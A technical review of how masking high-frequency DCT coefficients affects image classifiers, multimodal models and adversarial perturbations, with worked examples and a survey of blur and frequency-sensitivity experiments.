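# Masking high-frequency DCT components of images: effects on classifiers, multimodal models and adversarial perturbations

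## How a DCT mask changes an image and what it should do to a model's answer

A digital image can be written as a weighted sum of cosine patterns. Some patterns are coarse, like a single slow change from light to dark across the whole picture, and others are so fine that they flip from one pixel to the next. The discrete cosine transform (DCT) calculates the weight, or coefficient, of each pattern. Adding the weighted patterns together gives back the original pixels exactly. A DCT mask is an array of zeros and ones that sets some coefficients to zero and keeps the rest. If the mask removes the finest patterns before they are added together, the picture becomes slightly softer because it loses its high-frequency components, which carry the crispness of edges, fine texture and pixel noise.

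Some researchers delete fine patterns from an image to learn how much detail a vision model relies on. Others do it hoping to remove, or at least expose, a malicious change hidden there.

An image classifier scores every label on a fixed list, and its answer is the label with the highest score. A multimodal model, or vision-language model, takes an image and text, such as a question about the image, and answers in text.

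An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an image that an attacker computes to make a model answer wrongly. In the standard definition for classifiers, given in *Reconstruction Distortion of Learned Image Compression with Imperceptible Perturbations* (Sui, Li and colleagues, 2023), the attacker looks for a change d to an image x such that the top-scoring label for x + d differs from the correct label for x, while the size of d stays within a limit ε, the perturbation budget. Size usually means the largest change to any single pixel value (the L-infinity norm). Pixel values run from 0 to 255, so a budget of 8/255 lets the attacker raise or lower each value by up to 8. Some studies instead limit the Euclidean length of d (the L2 norm), which caps the total change but lets a few pixels change a lot.

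The simplest attack is the Fast Gradient Sign Method, which *On the Effectiveness of Low Frequency Perturbations* (Sharma, Ding and Brubaker, 2019) uses as its starting point. The attacker computes the gradient of the model's loss, which measures how fast the model's error grows as each pixel value rises. The attacker then keeps only the sign of each entry and multiplies it by ε, the largest change allowed, so every pixel value moves by ε in the direction that increases the error. Stronger attacks repeat this in many small steps.

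In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's weights and can compute the gradient directly. In a black-box attack, the attacker can estimate a good direction by querying the model many times, or compute the perturbation on a different model and hope it also works on the target, which is called a transfer attack. An untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong answer, while a targeted attack needs a particular one. An attack is adaptive if its designer knew about the defence or detector it had to get past. Adversarial training, a common defence, means training a model on attacked images so that it resists them.

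Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary images that a model answers correctly, and robust accuracy is the same share for attacked images. The attack success rate is the share of attacked images on which the attacker achieves their goal. Studies define that goal differently, so their success rates are not always comparable.

### The transform and the mask

Take a square image of N by N pixels, with x(i, j) the value in row i and column j. The two-dimensional type-II DCT, the usual version, is

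C(u, v) = a(u) a(v) Σᵢ Σⱼ x(i, j) cos(π(2i + 1)u / 2N) cos(π(2j + 1)v / 2N)

All indices run from 0 to N − 1, with a(0) = √(1/N) and a(u) = √(2/N) for every other u. The inverse transform (IDCT) runs the same kind of sum over coefficients instead of pixels:

x(i, j) = Σᵤ Σᵥ a(u) a(v) C(u, v) cos(π(2i + 1)u / 2N) cos(π(2j + 1)v / 2N)

*RobPI* (2026), a paper on private model inference, gives the transform pair in this form. The index u counts half-waves from top to bottom, and v counts them from left to right. C(0, 0) is proportional to the average brightness. The coefficients for coarse patterns are near it in the top-left corner of the array, and the one for the finest pattern is at the bottom right. For a colour image, the transform runs on each colour channel separately.

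The constants a(u) make the transform orthonormal, so it preserves length, as Guo, Frank and Weinberger (2018) note in *Low Frequency Adversarial Perturbation*. The sum of the squared coefficients (the energy) therefore equals the sum of the squared pixel values, and the energy that a mask removes is the sum of the squares of the deleted coefficients. *Tamper-evident Image using JPEG Fixed Points* (2025) writes the 8-pixel case as a matrix P whose inverse is its transpose. The DCT of an 8 by 8 block X is then PXPᵀ.

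Masking puts one multiplication between the transform and its inverse:

x′ = IDCT(M ⊙ DCT(x))

The sign ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication of the two arrays. *Low-Mid Adversarial Perturbation against Unauthorized Face Recognition System* (2022) applies this formula to face photographs to find which frequency bands a recognition system needs.

A square mask keeps coefficient (u, v) when both u and v are below a cut-off k. Sharma and colleagues use one with k = 128 on images 299 pixels wide, which keeps 128²/299², or about 18.3%, of the coefficients. A radial mask keeps a coefficient when √(u² + v²) is below k. It covers a quarter of a disc, about 79% of the square with the same k, and the coefficients it leaves out are all diagonal patterns. The choice of mask may matter because the square mask keeps diagonal frequencies that a learned filter removed first. *Low-Pass Filtering Improves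 Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* (2026) learned the filter's shape in training instead of fixing it in advance, and the diagonal frequencies faded earlier than the horizontal and vertical ones.

Masks can also be random or soft. *Robust Real-World Image Super-Resolution against Adversarial Attacks* (2022) draws the mask's zeros and ones at random from a Bernoulli distribution to protect models that enlarge images. A soft mask has weights between zero and one, so that coefficients fade out gradually as frequency rises. Masks can also be applied patch by patch. *Query-Efficient Hard-Label Black-Box Attack against Vision Transformers* (2024) keeps the top-left r by r coefficients of every image patch and uses another matrix of weights to spread the distortion over frequencies and patches.

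That attack on vision transformers masks the perturbation and leaves the image alone, as papers on attacks generally do. Sharma and colleagues confine perturbations to low, middle, high or random frequencies to see which kind fools a model. Sui and colleagues use a mask that keeps the higher half of the frequencies, the reverse of a low-pass filter, in order to hold the coarse content of an image steady while the attack alters the fine content. The formula is the same in all these cases, and since the DCT is linear, the two uses connect. Masking an attacked image gives

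IDCT(M ⊙ DCT(x + d)) = (x − x_high) + (d − d_high)

Here x_high and d_high are the parts of the image and the perturbation that the mask removes. The mask's effect on the perturbation does not depend on the image.

### JPEG rounds coefficients

JPEG compression also relies on the DCT, and it is tempting to think of it as a ready-made high-frequency mask. It's a different operation. A JPEG encoder converts the image into one brightness channel and two colour channels and cuts each into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels. It then transforms every block on its own, which gives 64 coefficients per block. Under the standard, CCITT's *Rec. T.81* (1992), the encoder next divides each coefficient by an entry Q of a quantisation table and rounds to the nearest whole number, and the decoder multiplies by Q again:

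C′ = Q × round(C / Q)

The JPEG standard offers example tables of rounding steps based on what human viewers can see. The first row of the brightness table, reprinted in *JPEG Still-Image Compression Standard*, is 16, 11, 10, 16, 24, 40, 51, 61. The steps are small for coarse patterns and large for fine ones, so small coefficients for fine patterns tend to become zero, while larger ones are kept in rounded form.

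The entry for the finest purely horizontal variation in the block is 61. A coefficient of 28 gives 28/61 = 0.46, which rounds to zero, while a coefficient of 32 gives 0.52, which rounds to one and comes back as 61. If an attack adds 4 to the coefficient of 28, the attacked and clean images therefore differ by 61 in that coefficient after compression, about fifteen times the original perturbation. If the attack adds 4 to a coefficient of 10, compression removes the change entirely. JPEG can also erase a coarse perturbation that a high-frequency mask would leave alone. For example, with an entry of 11, a coefficient that the attack raises from 44 to 48 comes back as 44.

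These are single cases, and on average compression acts more like the low-pass filter people expect. If every pixel value in a block changes by 8, the coefficients of the perturbation have a root-mean-square size of 8, because the transform preserves length. With a quantization step of 61, a coefficient rounds to zero if it is below about 30, so most of the fine part of the perturbation disappears where the image has little fine detail of its own. Much of the coarse part remains because a step of 11 lowers that threshold to 5.5. *Low-Mid Adversarial Perturbation* compared perturbations before and after compression and likewise found that JPEG mainly weakened the frequency bands above 50.

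*Learned JPEG Compression for DNN Vision* (2026) points out that JPEG's rounding function has a derivative of zero everywhere except at its jumps, where the derivative is undefined. Gradient-based attacks therefore have to approximate the rounding step. A fixed DCT mask is a matrix multiplication, so gradients pass through it exactly, and an attacker who knows the mask can include it in the calculation. Results on JPEG as a defence are therefore weak evidence about a mask as a defence, and vice versa.

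The effect of a mask also depends on block size. In a full-image DCT, each coefficient describes a pattern that spans the entire picture, while a block DCT describes each small square with only eight frequencies per axis. In an example from *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), a block that straddles a sharp edge has 83.1% of its energy in the top-left 2 by 2 coefficients and 92.4% in the top-left 4 by 4. The remaining 7.6% makes the edge sharp. If a mask deletes it in each block separately, neighbouring blocks lose different pieces of the same edge and no longer match at the seams, which produces the visible grid, or block artefact, seen in heavily compressed photographs.

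### Ringing, blur and resizing

A full-image mask produces no grid, but a hard cut-off leaves ripples beside sharp edges. Take a row of eight pixels with a clean step, four at 0 and four at 100, and delete the upper half of its DCT coefficients. The row becomes approximately

5.9, −7.7, −7.7, 25, 75, 107.7, 107.7, 94.1

The edge is now gradual, but the dark side dips below 0 and the light side rises above 100, values that did not exist in the original. This effect is called ringing. Software has to clip any values outside the permitted range of 0 to 255, which brings back a little of the high-frequency content that the mask removed.

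Fourier filters work in much the same way and ring for the same reason. *Optimizing Image Preparation and Compression for Face Recognition within 1024 Bytes* (2026) uses a typical one, which transforms a greyscale face photograph and deletes the upper 20% of the frequencies. The main difference is at the borders. The Fourier transform treats the image as if it repeated side by side, so a bright left edge meets a dark right edge and creates a jump that isn't in the scene. The DCT avoids this jump because it treats the image as if it were mirrored at its borders.

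Gaussian blur replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbourhood. The weights are all positive, so the result can't overshoot or ring. But blur has no cut-off, so it weakens every pattern except the constant one, and fine patterns most. A Gaussian with a standard deviation of 2.5 pixels, the best setting in *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment*, halves the strength of patterns about 15% of the way up the frequency range and leaves less than 0.1% of the strength of those at the midpoint. If the blur treats the image as mirrored at its borders, it is exactly equivalent to a soft DCT mask, whose weights fall smoothly as the frequency rises. A mask of zeros and ones can't reproduce this gradual fading. Shrinking an image is also a low-pass filter, and the same paper includes blurred and bicubically resized pictures that look nearly alike.

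Some evidence suggests that these differences matter little to a model. Sharma and colleagues repeated their attack experiments with a smoothing filter, and again by shrinking and re-enlarging the perturbation, and the results mirrored those of the low-frequency DCT mask. But they filtered only the perturbations, and ringing and block seams arise mostly from edges in the image, so their comparison can't rule out that such artefacts affect a model's answer.

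### Four pixels worked through

A row of four pixels shows why a mask can change an image very little but remove much of a perturbation. For N = 4, the highest-frequency cosine pattern, with its scaling constants included, is (0.271, −0.653, 0.653, −0.271). A row's coefficient is its dot product with this pattern. Suppose the image is the smooth ramp (10, 12, 14, 16) and the two possible perturbations are (1, −1, 1, −1) and (1, 1, −1, −1). Both perturbations change every pixel by 1 and have an energy of 4, so they meet the same limits on perturbation size.

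| Row of pixels | Coefficient 0 | Coefficient 1 | Coefficient 2 | Coefficient 3 | Energy lost if coefficient 3 goes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (10, 12, 14, 16) | 26 | −4.461 | 0 | −0.317 | 0.014% |
| (1, −1, 1, −1) | 0 | 0.765 | 0 | 1.848 | 85% |
| (1, 1, −1, −1) | 0 | 1.848 | 0 | −0.765 | 15% |

Deleting coefficient 3 changes the ramp only slightly, to (10.09, 11.79, 14.21, 15.91), and rounding these values to whole numbers restores the original ramp. The same deletion shrinks the alternating perturbation to (0.5, 0.21, −0.21, −0.5).

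Masking changes the perturbation (1, 1, −1, −1) to (1.21, 0.5, −0.5, −1.21). This removes 15% of its energy but increases its largest pixel change from 1 to 1.21. A mask can therefore push individual pixel changes beyond the attacker's limit, even though it can never raise the perturbation's energy.

The percentages also illustrate how high frequencies leak into a "low-frequency" attack, an effect that *A Frequency Perspective of Adversarial Robustness* (2021) describes. L-infinity attacks keep only the signs of a pattern. Doing this to the pure coarse pattern (0.653, 0.271, −0.271, −0.653), which has no high-frequency content, gives the row (1, 1, −1, −1), which has 15%. So a "low-frequency" attack under an L-infinity budget isn't strictly low-frequency, whereas one under an L2 budget can be.

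### The first-order prediction

A mask's effect on the answer depends on which patterns it removes as well as how much energy, because a model responds more strongly to some patterns than to others. A natural measure to track is the margin m, the score of the right label minus the highest score among the other labels. The answer is correct when m is positive. Guo and colleagues use the same difference in the loss function that their attack minimises. For a multimodal model that picks from fixed options, the log-probabilities of the options can serve as the scores.

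Let g be the gradient of the margin at the attacked image x + d. Masking subtracts x_high and d_high from that image. For a small enough change the margin moves in proportion to the gradient, so

m(x′) ≈ m(x + d) − g·x_high − g·d_high

where x′ is the masked version of the attacked image and the dots stand for dot products. The term −g·x_high is the cost, or occasionally the benefit, of losing real detail. The term −g·d_high is the recovery from losing part of the attack. The attacker chose d to lower the margin, so g·d is normally negative, and if a good share of the harm lies in the fine patterns, then g·d_high is negative too and its removal raises the margin.

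The same products can be computed frequency by frequency. Guo and colleagues show that the gradient with respect to the DCT coefficients is the DCT of the pixel gradient. If G and D are the DCTs of g and d, then g·d_high is the sum of G(u, v) D(u, v) over the deleted coefficients. A deleted frequency contributes to this sum only if the perturbation contains it and the model is sensitive to it.

For example, suppose a toy classifier on the four pixels has the margin m(x) = ½(−x₁ + x₂ − x₃ + x₄) − 1. On the ramp (10, 12, 14, 16), the margin is 1 and the answer is correct. A Fast Gradient Sign attack with a budget of 1 moves each pixel against the gradient, adding (1, −1, 1, −1). The margin drops to −1 and the answer is wrong. Deleting coefficient 3 removes its contributions to the margin from the image (g·x_high = 0.29) and from the attack (g·d_high = −1.71). The margin therefore rises by 1.41,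 to 0.41, and the answer is correct again.

Another classifier compares the right half of the row with the left half, with margin m(x) = ½(−x₁ − x₂ + x₃ + x₄) − 3. Its margin on the ramp is also 1, and the same attack with the same budget again lowers it to −1, this time with the perturbation (1, 1, −1, −1). The mask raises the margin by only 0.41, to −0.59, so the attack still succeeds. This model's gradient is coarse, so an attacker who simply follows it produces a perturbation that mostly survives the mask.

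A mask can also do damage without any attacker. If the alternating classifier's constant is −1.8 instead of −1, its margin on the clean ramp is only 0.2. Masking lowers that margin by 0.29 to −0.09, so the correct answer becomes wrong. The Fourier filter in *Optimizing Image Preparation* did harm of this kind, making face recognition on greyscale photographs clearly worse. The project did not build a colour version.

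The mask can also partly succeed, removing the attacker's answer without restoring the correct one, and this is still useful for detecting attacks. The relevant margin here is the model's current answer over its nearest rival. When an ordinary image has a comfortable margin, removing x_high should not change the answer. If masking does change the answer, to any label, the original answer depended on fine detail. Detectors that compare answers before and after masking treat such a change as evidence of an attack. The evidence is not conclusive, because masking would also have changed the answer for the ordinary ramp with a margin of 0.2.

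The effects of x_high and d_high on the model's answer depend on their direction as well as their size. In the eight-pixel step above, the mask removed a typical 14 units per pixel of real image, more than an attack with a budget of 8 could add. But the attacker aligns every entry of d with the gradient, and image detail isn't chosen that way. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. If the entries of the gradient follow a bell curve, a sign attack moves the margin about 300 times as far as a random change of the same length would. A mask can thus remove much more image than perturbation and still do more good than harm, provided that the model makes little use of the lost detail. Real edges and textures aren't random directions, though. Models learn from them, and only experiments can settle how much a model depends on the finest ones.

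The prediction fails completely when the perturbation has nothing in the deleted band. Guo and colleagues restricted a white-box attack to the lowest eighth of the frequency range along each axis, which left 2,352 adjustable numbers instead of 150,528. The attack still succeeded on every image, with a mean squared distortion about two and a half times that of the unrestricted attack. For any square mask that keeps those frequencies, d_high is zero, so the mask removes image content but none of the perturbation.

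The approximation can be inaccurate because scores don't change linearly with the image, and the closest competing label can change between the attacked image and the masked one. Replacing g with the average gradient along the straight line between the two images would make the equation exact, but that requires knowing how the model behaves along the whole line. The approximation is a fair guide for a mild mask, but the effect of a mask that deletes most of the spectrum needs to be tested by experiment.

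### The cut-off and the model's input size

Most models resize a photograph before processing it, and shrinking it already acts as a low-pass filter. The DCT index u counts half-waves across the picture regardless of the number of pixels, which makes it useful for comparing image sizes. A picture 2,000 pixels wide can hold up to 1,999 half-waves across its width, and one 448 pixels wide can hold up to 447. Shrinking the first to the second discards roughly the top 78% of the frequency range along each axis and leaves about 5% of the coefficients in the two-dimensional array.

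Suppose an experimenter masks the upper half of the frequencies in the 2,000-pixel original, passes the result to a model with a 448-pixel input, and finds that the answers don't change. The experimenter learns almost nothing about the model from this, because resizing would have removed those frequencies anyway. To remove the upper half of the frequencies that would reach the model, the mask needs a cut-off at u = 224, which keeps only 11% of the original range.

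The same confusion affects descriptions of attacks. If an attacker computes a perturbation at 448 pixels and someone enlarges the result smoothly to 2,000, the whole perturbation falls in the lowest 22% of the new range. It is then low-frequency relative to the file, even though it may contain the finest patterns that the model's input can hold. Band numbers are also ambiguous without an image size, because band 50 lies at 45% of the range in a 112-pixel image and at 20% in a 250-pixel one. Guo and colleagues avoid this by stating their cut-off as a fraction of the image width. Sharma and colleagues' cut-off, 128 out of 299, converts to 43%.

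The method of shrinking matters too. If software keeps only every second pixel, the alternating perturbation (1, −1, 1, −1) becomes (1, 1), a uniform brightening. This change from the finest pattern to the coarsest is called aliasing, and no later mask can separate the result from the image's real brightness. Averaging neighbouring pairs instead gives (0, 0), which removes the perturbation. Good resizing software blurs the image before discarding pixels, but its cut-off is gradual, so a little of the detail just above the new limit remains as false coarse patterns. An experimenter can avoid most of this by applying the mask after resizing, to the pixels that enter the model.

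Some multimodal models cut a large picture into tiles and process each tile at full input size. The relevant width is then the total number of pixels across the tiles that span the picture. With four 448-pixel tiles side by side, the 2,000-pixel photograph shrinks only to 1,792 pixels and loses about 10% of its frequency range, compared with 78% for a single tile. A mask on the original file that would not affect a single-tile model can therefore remove much of what a tiled model receives.

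## Experiments that remove high frequencies from ordinary images shown to classifiers

Experimenters can measure how much a classifier depends on fine detail by removing high frequencies from ordinary, unperturbed photographs and counting how many it classifies correctly. The main experiments of this kind use Gaussian blur, Fourier masks or resizing instead of a DCT mask. Most involve convolutional networks, which slide small grids of learned weights (kernels) across an image.

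Converting an image to DCT coefficients seems to have little effect on a classifier's accuracy by itself. In *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness in the Spatial Frequency Domain*, Liao, Yeh and colleagues (2024) replaced the first layers of four convolutional networks with an 8 by 8 block DCT that kept every coefficient, and trained the networks on three image collections. Clean accuracy stayed within three percentage points of the original designs in all twelve comparisons. If a filter lowers accuracy by much more than that, the drop is probably due to the frequencies it removed.

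### Blurred photographs, people and networks

Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018), in *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, compared people with three convolutional networks on twelve kinds of image distortion, including Gaussian blur. They grouped photographs from ImageNet, a large labelled collection with 1,000 narrow categories, into 16 everyday categories such as dog, car and chair. A network's answer was the everyday category whose ImageNet labels had the highest total probability. In the blur experiment, six people saw each greyscale picture for 200 milliseconds, followed by a noise pattern that limited further visual processing. They then clicked on one of the 16 categories, so guessing would be right 6.25% of the time.

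The standard deviation of the blur ranged from 1 to 40 pixels. On a 224-pixel input, the mildest setting halves the strength of patterns about 37% of the way up the frequency range. The strongest setting halves the strength of patterns with only two half-waves across the picture, so it removes far more than fine detail.

People were more accurate than all three networks on blurred pictures, and the gap was among the larger ones in the study. As the pictures became harder, people still spread their answers roughly evenly over the 16 categories, while the networks increasingly favoured a few. Under strong pixel noise, one network labelled almost every picture "bottle". Such a network still classifies bottles correctly, so accuracy on a single category can be misleading once a filter has degraded the images.

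The gap in blur robustness between people and networks lasted for some years. *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?* (Wichmann and Geirhos, 2023) reviewed a follow-up with 52 networks and more than 85,000 human trials, in which none of the networks came close to people on low-pass filtered images. Those networks date from 2021 or earlier, so the result may not hold for current models.

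Wang, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *High-frequency Component Helps Explain the Generalization of Convolutional Neural Networks*, made the stronger claim that a network can base its answer on detail that people barely see. They used a radial Fourier mask to split each photograph in CIFAR-10, a collection of 32-pixel-wide photographs in ten categories, into a coarse part and a fine part. The coarse part contained every frequency within a radius of 12 from the centre of the spectrum, about 44% of the coefficients, and the fine part contained the rest.

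Wang and colleagues show eight photographs for which a ResNet-18 network classified the original and the fine part correctly but the coarse part incorrectly. To a person, the coarse part looks almost identical to the original, and the fine part is close to invisible. Wang and colleagues selected these eight, so the examples prove that this can happen but not how often.

They tested an object detector on 5,000 ordinary photographs, and it scored 35.6% in mean average precision, a measure that covers both the labels and the positions of detected objects. With a radius of 128 this time, it scored 27.5% on the coarse parts and 10.7% on the fine parts. Yet in 1,684 of the photographs, the detector recognised some objects better after the filter removed the fine detail. The first-order prediction allows for this, because the removed detail can count against the right answer as well as for it.

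Wang and colleagues also smoothed the kernels in the first layer of a trained network by adding to each weight a fraction ρ of its eight neighbours, which makes the layer relatively less sensitive to fine patterns. Clean accuracy fell as smoothing increased, from 85.6% without smoothing to 81.5% at ρ = 0.1, 67.4% at ρ = 0.5 and 63.1% at ρ = 1. Adding neighbours can also make the weights larger overall, however, so some of the loss could come from later layers receiving signals on a scale that did not occur in training.

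### Missing evidence or unfamiliar images

The same doubt applies to nearly every experiment that filters images for an already trained network. Accuracy might fall because the filter removed evidence needed for the correct answer, or because the filtered image looks unlike anything in the training set and the network handles it badly, even though the evidence is still there. A filtering test shows that the network's answers depend on a band of frequencies, but it can't distinguish between these two causes.

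If a network trained on filtered images classifies them well, the filter left enough information to recognize them. Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019) report results that allow a similar comparison on CIFAR-10 in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, although they ran the experiment for a different purpose. Their ordinary network correctly classified 96.3% of clean images and 72.7% of images with Gaussian blur, averaged over five strengths. Networks trained on most of the other distortions in their benchmark, including defocus, glass and zoom blur but not Gaussian blur, correctly classified 94.5% of the Gaussian-blurred images.

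So the blurred images still contained enough information for 94.5% accuracy. About 22 of the 24 percentage points that the ordinary network lost came from its inability to use the remaining information. The networks in the second group had never trained on Gaussian blur, but they had trained on images that looked fairly similar.

Yin and colleagues also trained and tested an ImageNet network on images passed through a fixed low-pass Fourier mask. The mask kept a central square of 45 by 45 frequencies, about 4% of the coefficients if the input was the usual 224 by 224 pixels. Accuracy on clean images was 70.8%, compared with 76.2% for a network trained without the mask. On CIFAR-10, a mask that kept 22% of the coefficients reduced accuracy from 96.3% to 92.4%.

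Networks can still classify many images correctly after much harsher filtering. Yin and colleagues trained and tested ImageNet networks on pictures filtered until they looked like blobs of colour, and accuracy stayed above 30%, compared with 0.1% for guessing among 1,000 categories. Networks trained and tested on only the finest patterns, which are nearly invisible to people, reached about 50%. Much of the information about an object's category appears at more than one scale, so a network can often classify images without one frequency band if it has learned to use another.

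This result seems to clash with an experiment by Wang and colleagues, who trained networks on only the coarse or only the fine parts of CIFAR-10 images and tested them on the originals. The networks trained on coarse parts scored 61.7% to 77.1%, depending on the radius. Those trained on fine parts scored 20.0% at a radius of 4 and 9% to 13% at larger radii, close to the 10% expected from guessing. Wang and colleagues conclude that coarse information generalises much better.

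The networks trained on fine patterns scored near chance, but their test images contained strong coarse patterns that they had never encountered in training. Yin and colleagues applied the same filter in training and testing, and networks given only fine patterns did well. The two studies used different image collections, so the comparison isn't exact. Still, the near-chance scores are probably due in large part to the unfamiliar test images, which makes them weak evidence that fine patterns carry little information about the category.

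The human advantage on blurred pictures also shrinks or disappears when networks are trained on such pictures. In *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, Geirhos and colleagues trained a separate network from scratch on each distortion, and each network beat people by a large margin on its own distortion. *Training for object recognition with increasing spatial frequency* compared three training schedules on ten categories. The network trained only on unfiltered images did very poorly on the most strongly low-pass filtered ones, while people did well without practice. A network trained on a mixture of filtered and unfiltered images beat people by about 10%. The third schedule started with filtered images and gradually moved to sharp ones. After it, the network did no better on the most blurred images than the one trained only on unfiltered images. Networks evidently need continued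 exposure to blurred pictures to keep recognising them well.

Retraining doesn't give networks a general tolerance for distorted images. Geirhos and colleagues trained one network on every distortion except uniform noise, and another on every distortion except salt-and-pepper noise, which turns random pixels black or white. Both training sets included blurred images. The networks scored 11% to 14% on the noise they had missed, while networks trained on that noise scored above 70%. People coped with all the distortions in the study, most of which they had presumably never seen before. Their advantage in the blur experiment may therefore have as much to do with handling unfamiliar images as with spatial frequency.

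A retrained network's accuracy shows that the information is present in the images, but the original network may have relied on something else, because retraining can change which frequencies a network is able to use. *Does training with blurred images bring convolutional neural networks closer to humans* tested networks on narrow frequency bands, made by subtracting one blurred copy of an image from another. Networks trained on both blurred and sharp images recognised objects over a wider range of bands than the other models did.

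### How training changes the bands a network uses

Adding a pattern at one frequency shows a network's sensitivities in more detail than removing a band. Yin and colleagues scaled a single Fourier wave to a fixed L2 norm and randomly added it to or subtracted it from each test image. They repeated this for each frequency and mapped the error rates. A network with ordinary training was sensitive to waves at every frequency except the lowest. Some single waves reduced ImageNet accuracy from 76% to below 30%.

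They compared this with two other kinds of training. One adds random Gaussian noise to the training images, and the other is adversarial training. Both made CIFAR-10 networks far less sensitive to high-frequency waves and somewhat more sensitive to the very lowest. A plausible reason is that noise and adversarial perturbations make fine patterns unreliable during training, so the network learns to give them less weight. (Adversarial perturbations also have a spectrum of their own, which depends on the network under attack.)

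Noise training and adversarial training both lower accuracy on clean images. On CIFAR-10, ordinary training gave 96.3%, noise training 93.7% and adversarial training 87.3%. *Improving robustness against common corruptions with frequency biased models* (2021) likewise describes how training that disturbs high frequencies makes a network rely on them less and protects it against noise, but considerably lowers performance on clean images. Noise training also lowered accuracy under fog, which is mostly a low-frequency distortion. Yin and colleagues' noise-trained network scored 71.9% on foggy images, compared with 90.0% for the ordinary one.

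A distortion's frequency content does not by itself determine how well a network copes with it. Yin and colleagues trained a network on random noise with the same average spectrum as fog. The network became less sensitive to low-frequency waves, as expected, but it got worse at classifying foggy images. At the highest fog level its accuracy was 46.3%, compared with 74.3% for a network with ordinary training. Fog has a spatial structure that noise with the same spectrum lacks, so training on the noise does not necessarily prepare a network for fog.

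Li, Ortega Caro and colleagues (2023), in *Robust deep learning object recognition models rely on low frequency information*, devised a test that fills every frequency band. They combined two photographs from different categories, taking the Fourier components below a mixing frequency from the first and those above it from the second. The network can then classify the combined image as either category. The reversal frequency is the mixing frequency at which the two classifications are equally likely. A low value means that a small low-frequency portion of the first photograph is enough to decide the classification.

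The reversal frequency was 0.53, as a fraction of the highest frequency along an axis, for a ResNet-18 with ordinary training on greyscale CIFAR-10 images. Li and colleagues compared this network with one also trained to treat pairs of images as similar when a mouse's visual cortex responded to them similarly. The second network had a reversal frequency of 0.37 and withstood larger adversarial perturbations. Training with recordings from monkeys produced a smaller shift, from 0.43 to 0.38, in a different architecture. The difference between the shifts makes biological sense, since the researchers calculate that the mouse neurons prefer about 2.7 cycles per image and the monkey neurons about 16.

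Li and colleagues also examined CIFAR-10 networks that other groups had built to resist attacks or common distortions, and all of them had lower reversal frequencies than the ordinary networks. This is a correlation, but Li and colleagues also tested the effect of blurring directly by training networks with a fixed Gaussian blur applied to their inputs. With a standard deviation of 1.5 pixels, which halves the strength of patterns a quarter of the way up the frequency range, a network still had about 90% accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images and was more robust than the ordinary networks.

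In a series of blurred networks, accuracy on distorted images peaked at an intermediate level of blur. On ImageNet, the other robust networks lay further from the curve traced by the blurred ones than on CIFAR-10. Li and colleagues suggest that some robust features in larger images may not be coarse. Another possible reason is that they trained the blurred CIFAR-10 networks from scratch but only fine-tuned the ImageNet ones, which may have kept some of their earlier behavior.

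Hybrid images show which of two conflicting frequency bands determines a network's answer, but not how wide a range of frequencies the network uses. *Spatial-frequency channels, shape bias, and adversarial robustness* (2023), by Subramanian and colleagues, measures that width with critical band masking, a method from neuroscience. The experimenter adds noise in one narrow frequency band at a time and records how much recognition accuracy falls. The bands where noise lowers accuracy make up the observer's "channel".

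Earlier studies had found that people recognise letters and striped patterns through a frequency channel about one octave wide, so its highest frequency is about twice its lowest. Subramanian and colleagues tested 14 people and 76 networks on photographs in 16 categories. The networks' channel was more than twice as wide as the human one, and adversarial training made it even wider.

A wider channel is compatible with the finding that adversarial training pushes networks towards low frequencies, because channel width is measured in octaves, which are ratios. A channel from 10 to 40 cycles per image covers two octaves, while one from 4 to 32 covers three, even though it ends at a lower frequency. Adversarially trained networks may extend their range downwards in this way. This matters for mask design because a network with a wide channel can lose its highest frequencies and still have many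 it can use, but noise in almost any band can harm it.

### Blurring images to make a model err as people do

More recent work tests whether a filter can change the kind of mistakes a model makes. Researchers had found that when Imagen, a text-to-image generator, was used as a classifier, its errors resembled people's more closely than those of any earlier model. They suspected that this was because it had learned to generate images. In *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models*, Wolff, Klein and colleagues note that Imagen also shrinks its inputs to 64 by 64 pixels, which acts as a low-pass filter.

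They tested this explanation on OpenCLIP ViT-H-14, a model trained to match pictures with captions, which classifies an image by choosing the label whose text fits best. Without retraining the model, they blurred the test images, or shrank them to 64 pixels and enlarged them again, and compared the model's answers with those that people had given to the unblurred versions. The benchmark consists of 17 sets of images, most of them already distorted. People had viewed each image for 200 milliseconds.

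Error consistency measures whether two observers tend to be right and wrong on the same images, beyond what their accuracies would produce by chance. If their accuracies are a₁ and a₂, independent observers would agree on being right or wrong with probability

p_exp = a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂)

If they actually agree on a share p_obs of the images, error consistency is

κ = (p_obs − p_exp) / (1 − p_exp)

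A κ of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the agreement expected by chance. If a person and a model each get 80 of 100 images right, chance agreement is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. If both are wrong on the same 10 images, both are right on 70, so they agree on 80 images and κ = (0.80 − 0.68) / 0.32, or about 0.38.

Shape bias is measured on 1,200 images whose shape and texture belong to different categories, such as a cat's outline filled with elephant skin. It is the share of answers that match the shape, among those that match either the shape or the texture. A model that matches the shape on 96 images, the texture on 4 and neither on the other 1,100 has a shape bias of 0.96. Humans score the same, so a high shape bias doesn't guarantee good recognition.

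| Observer or model | Error consistency with people | Shape bias | Accuracy on the benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, on average | 0.43 | 0.96 | 0.72 |
| Imagen | 0.31 | 0.99 | 0.71 |
| OpenCLIP ViT-H-14, no filter | 0.28 | 0.60 | 0.78 |
| OpenCLIP, resized to 64 pixels | 0.35 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| OpenCLIP, Gaussian blur of 2.5 pixels | 0.37 | 0.96 | 0.72 |
| OpenCLIP, learned Fourier filter | 0.38 | 0.95 | 0.73 |

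Both simple filters raised OpenCLIP's error consistency above Imagen's, even though OpenCLIP does not generate images. This is good evidence that Imagen's low resolution is enough to explain its human-like errors. As the blur got stronger, shape bias kept rising, while error consistency peaked and then fell.

The model given blurred images was six points less accurate than the one given unfiltered images, and resizing lowered accuracy by three points. The benchmark is full of distorted images, so we can't infer from these figures how the same blur would affect accuracy on clean photographs.

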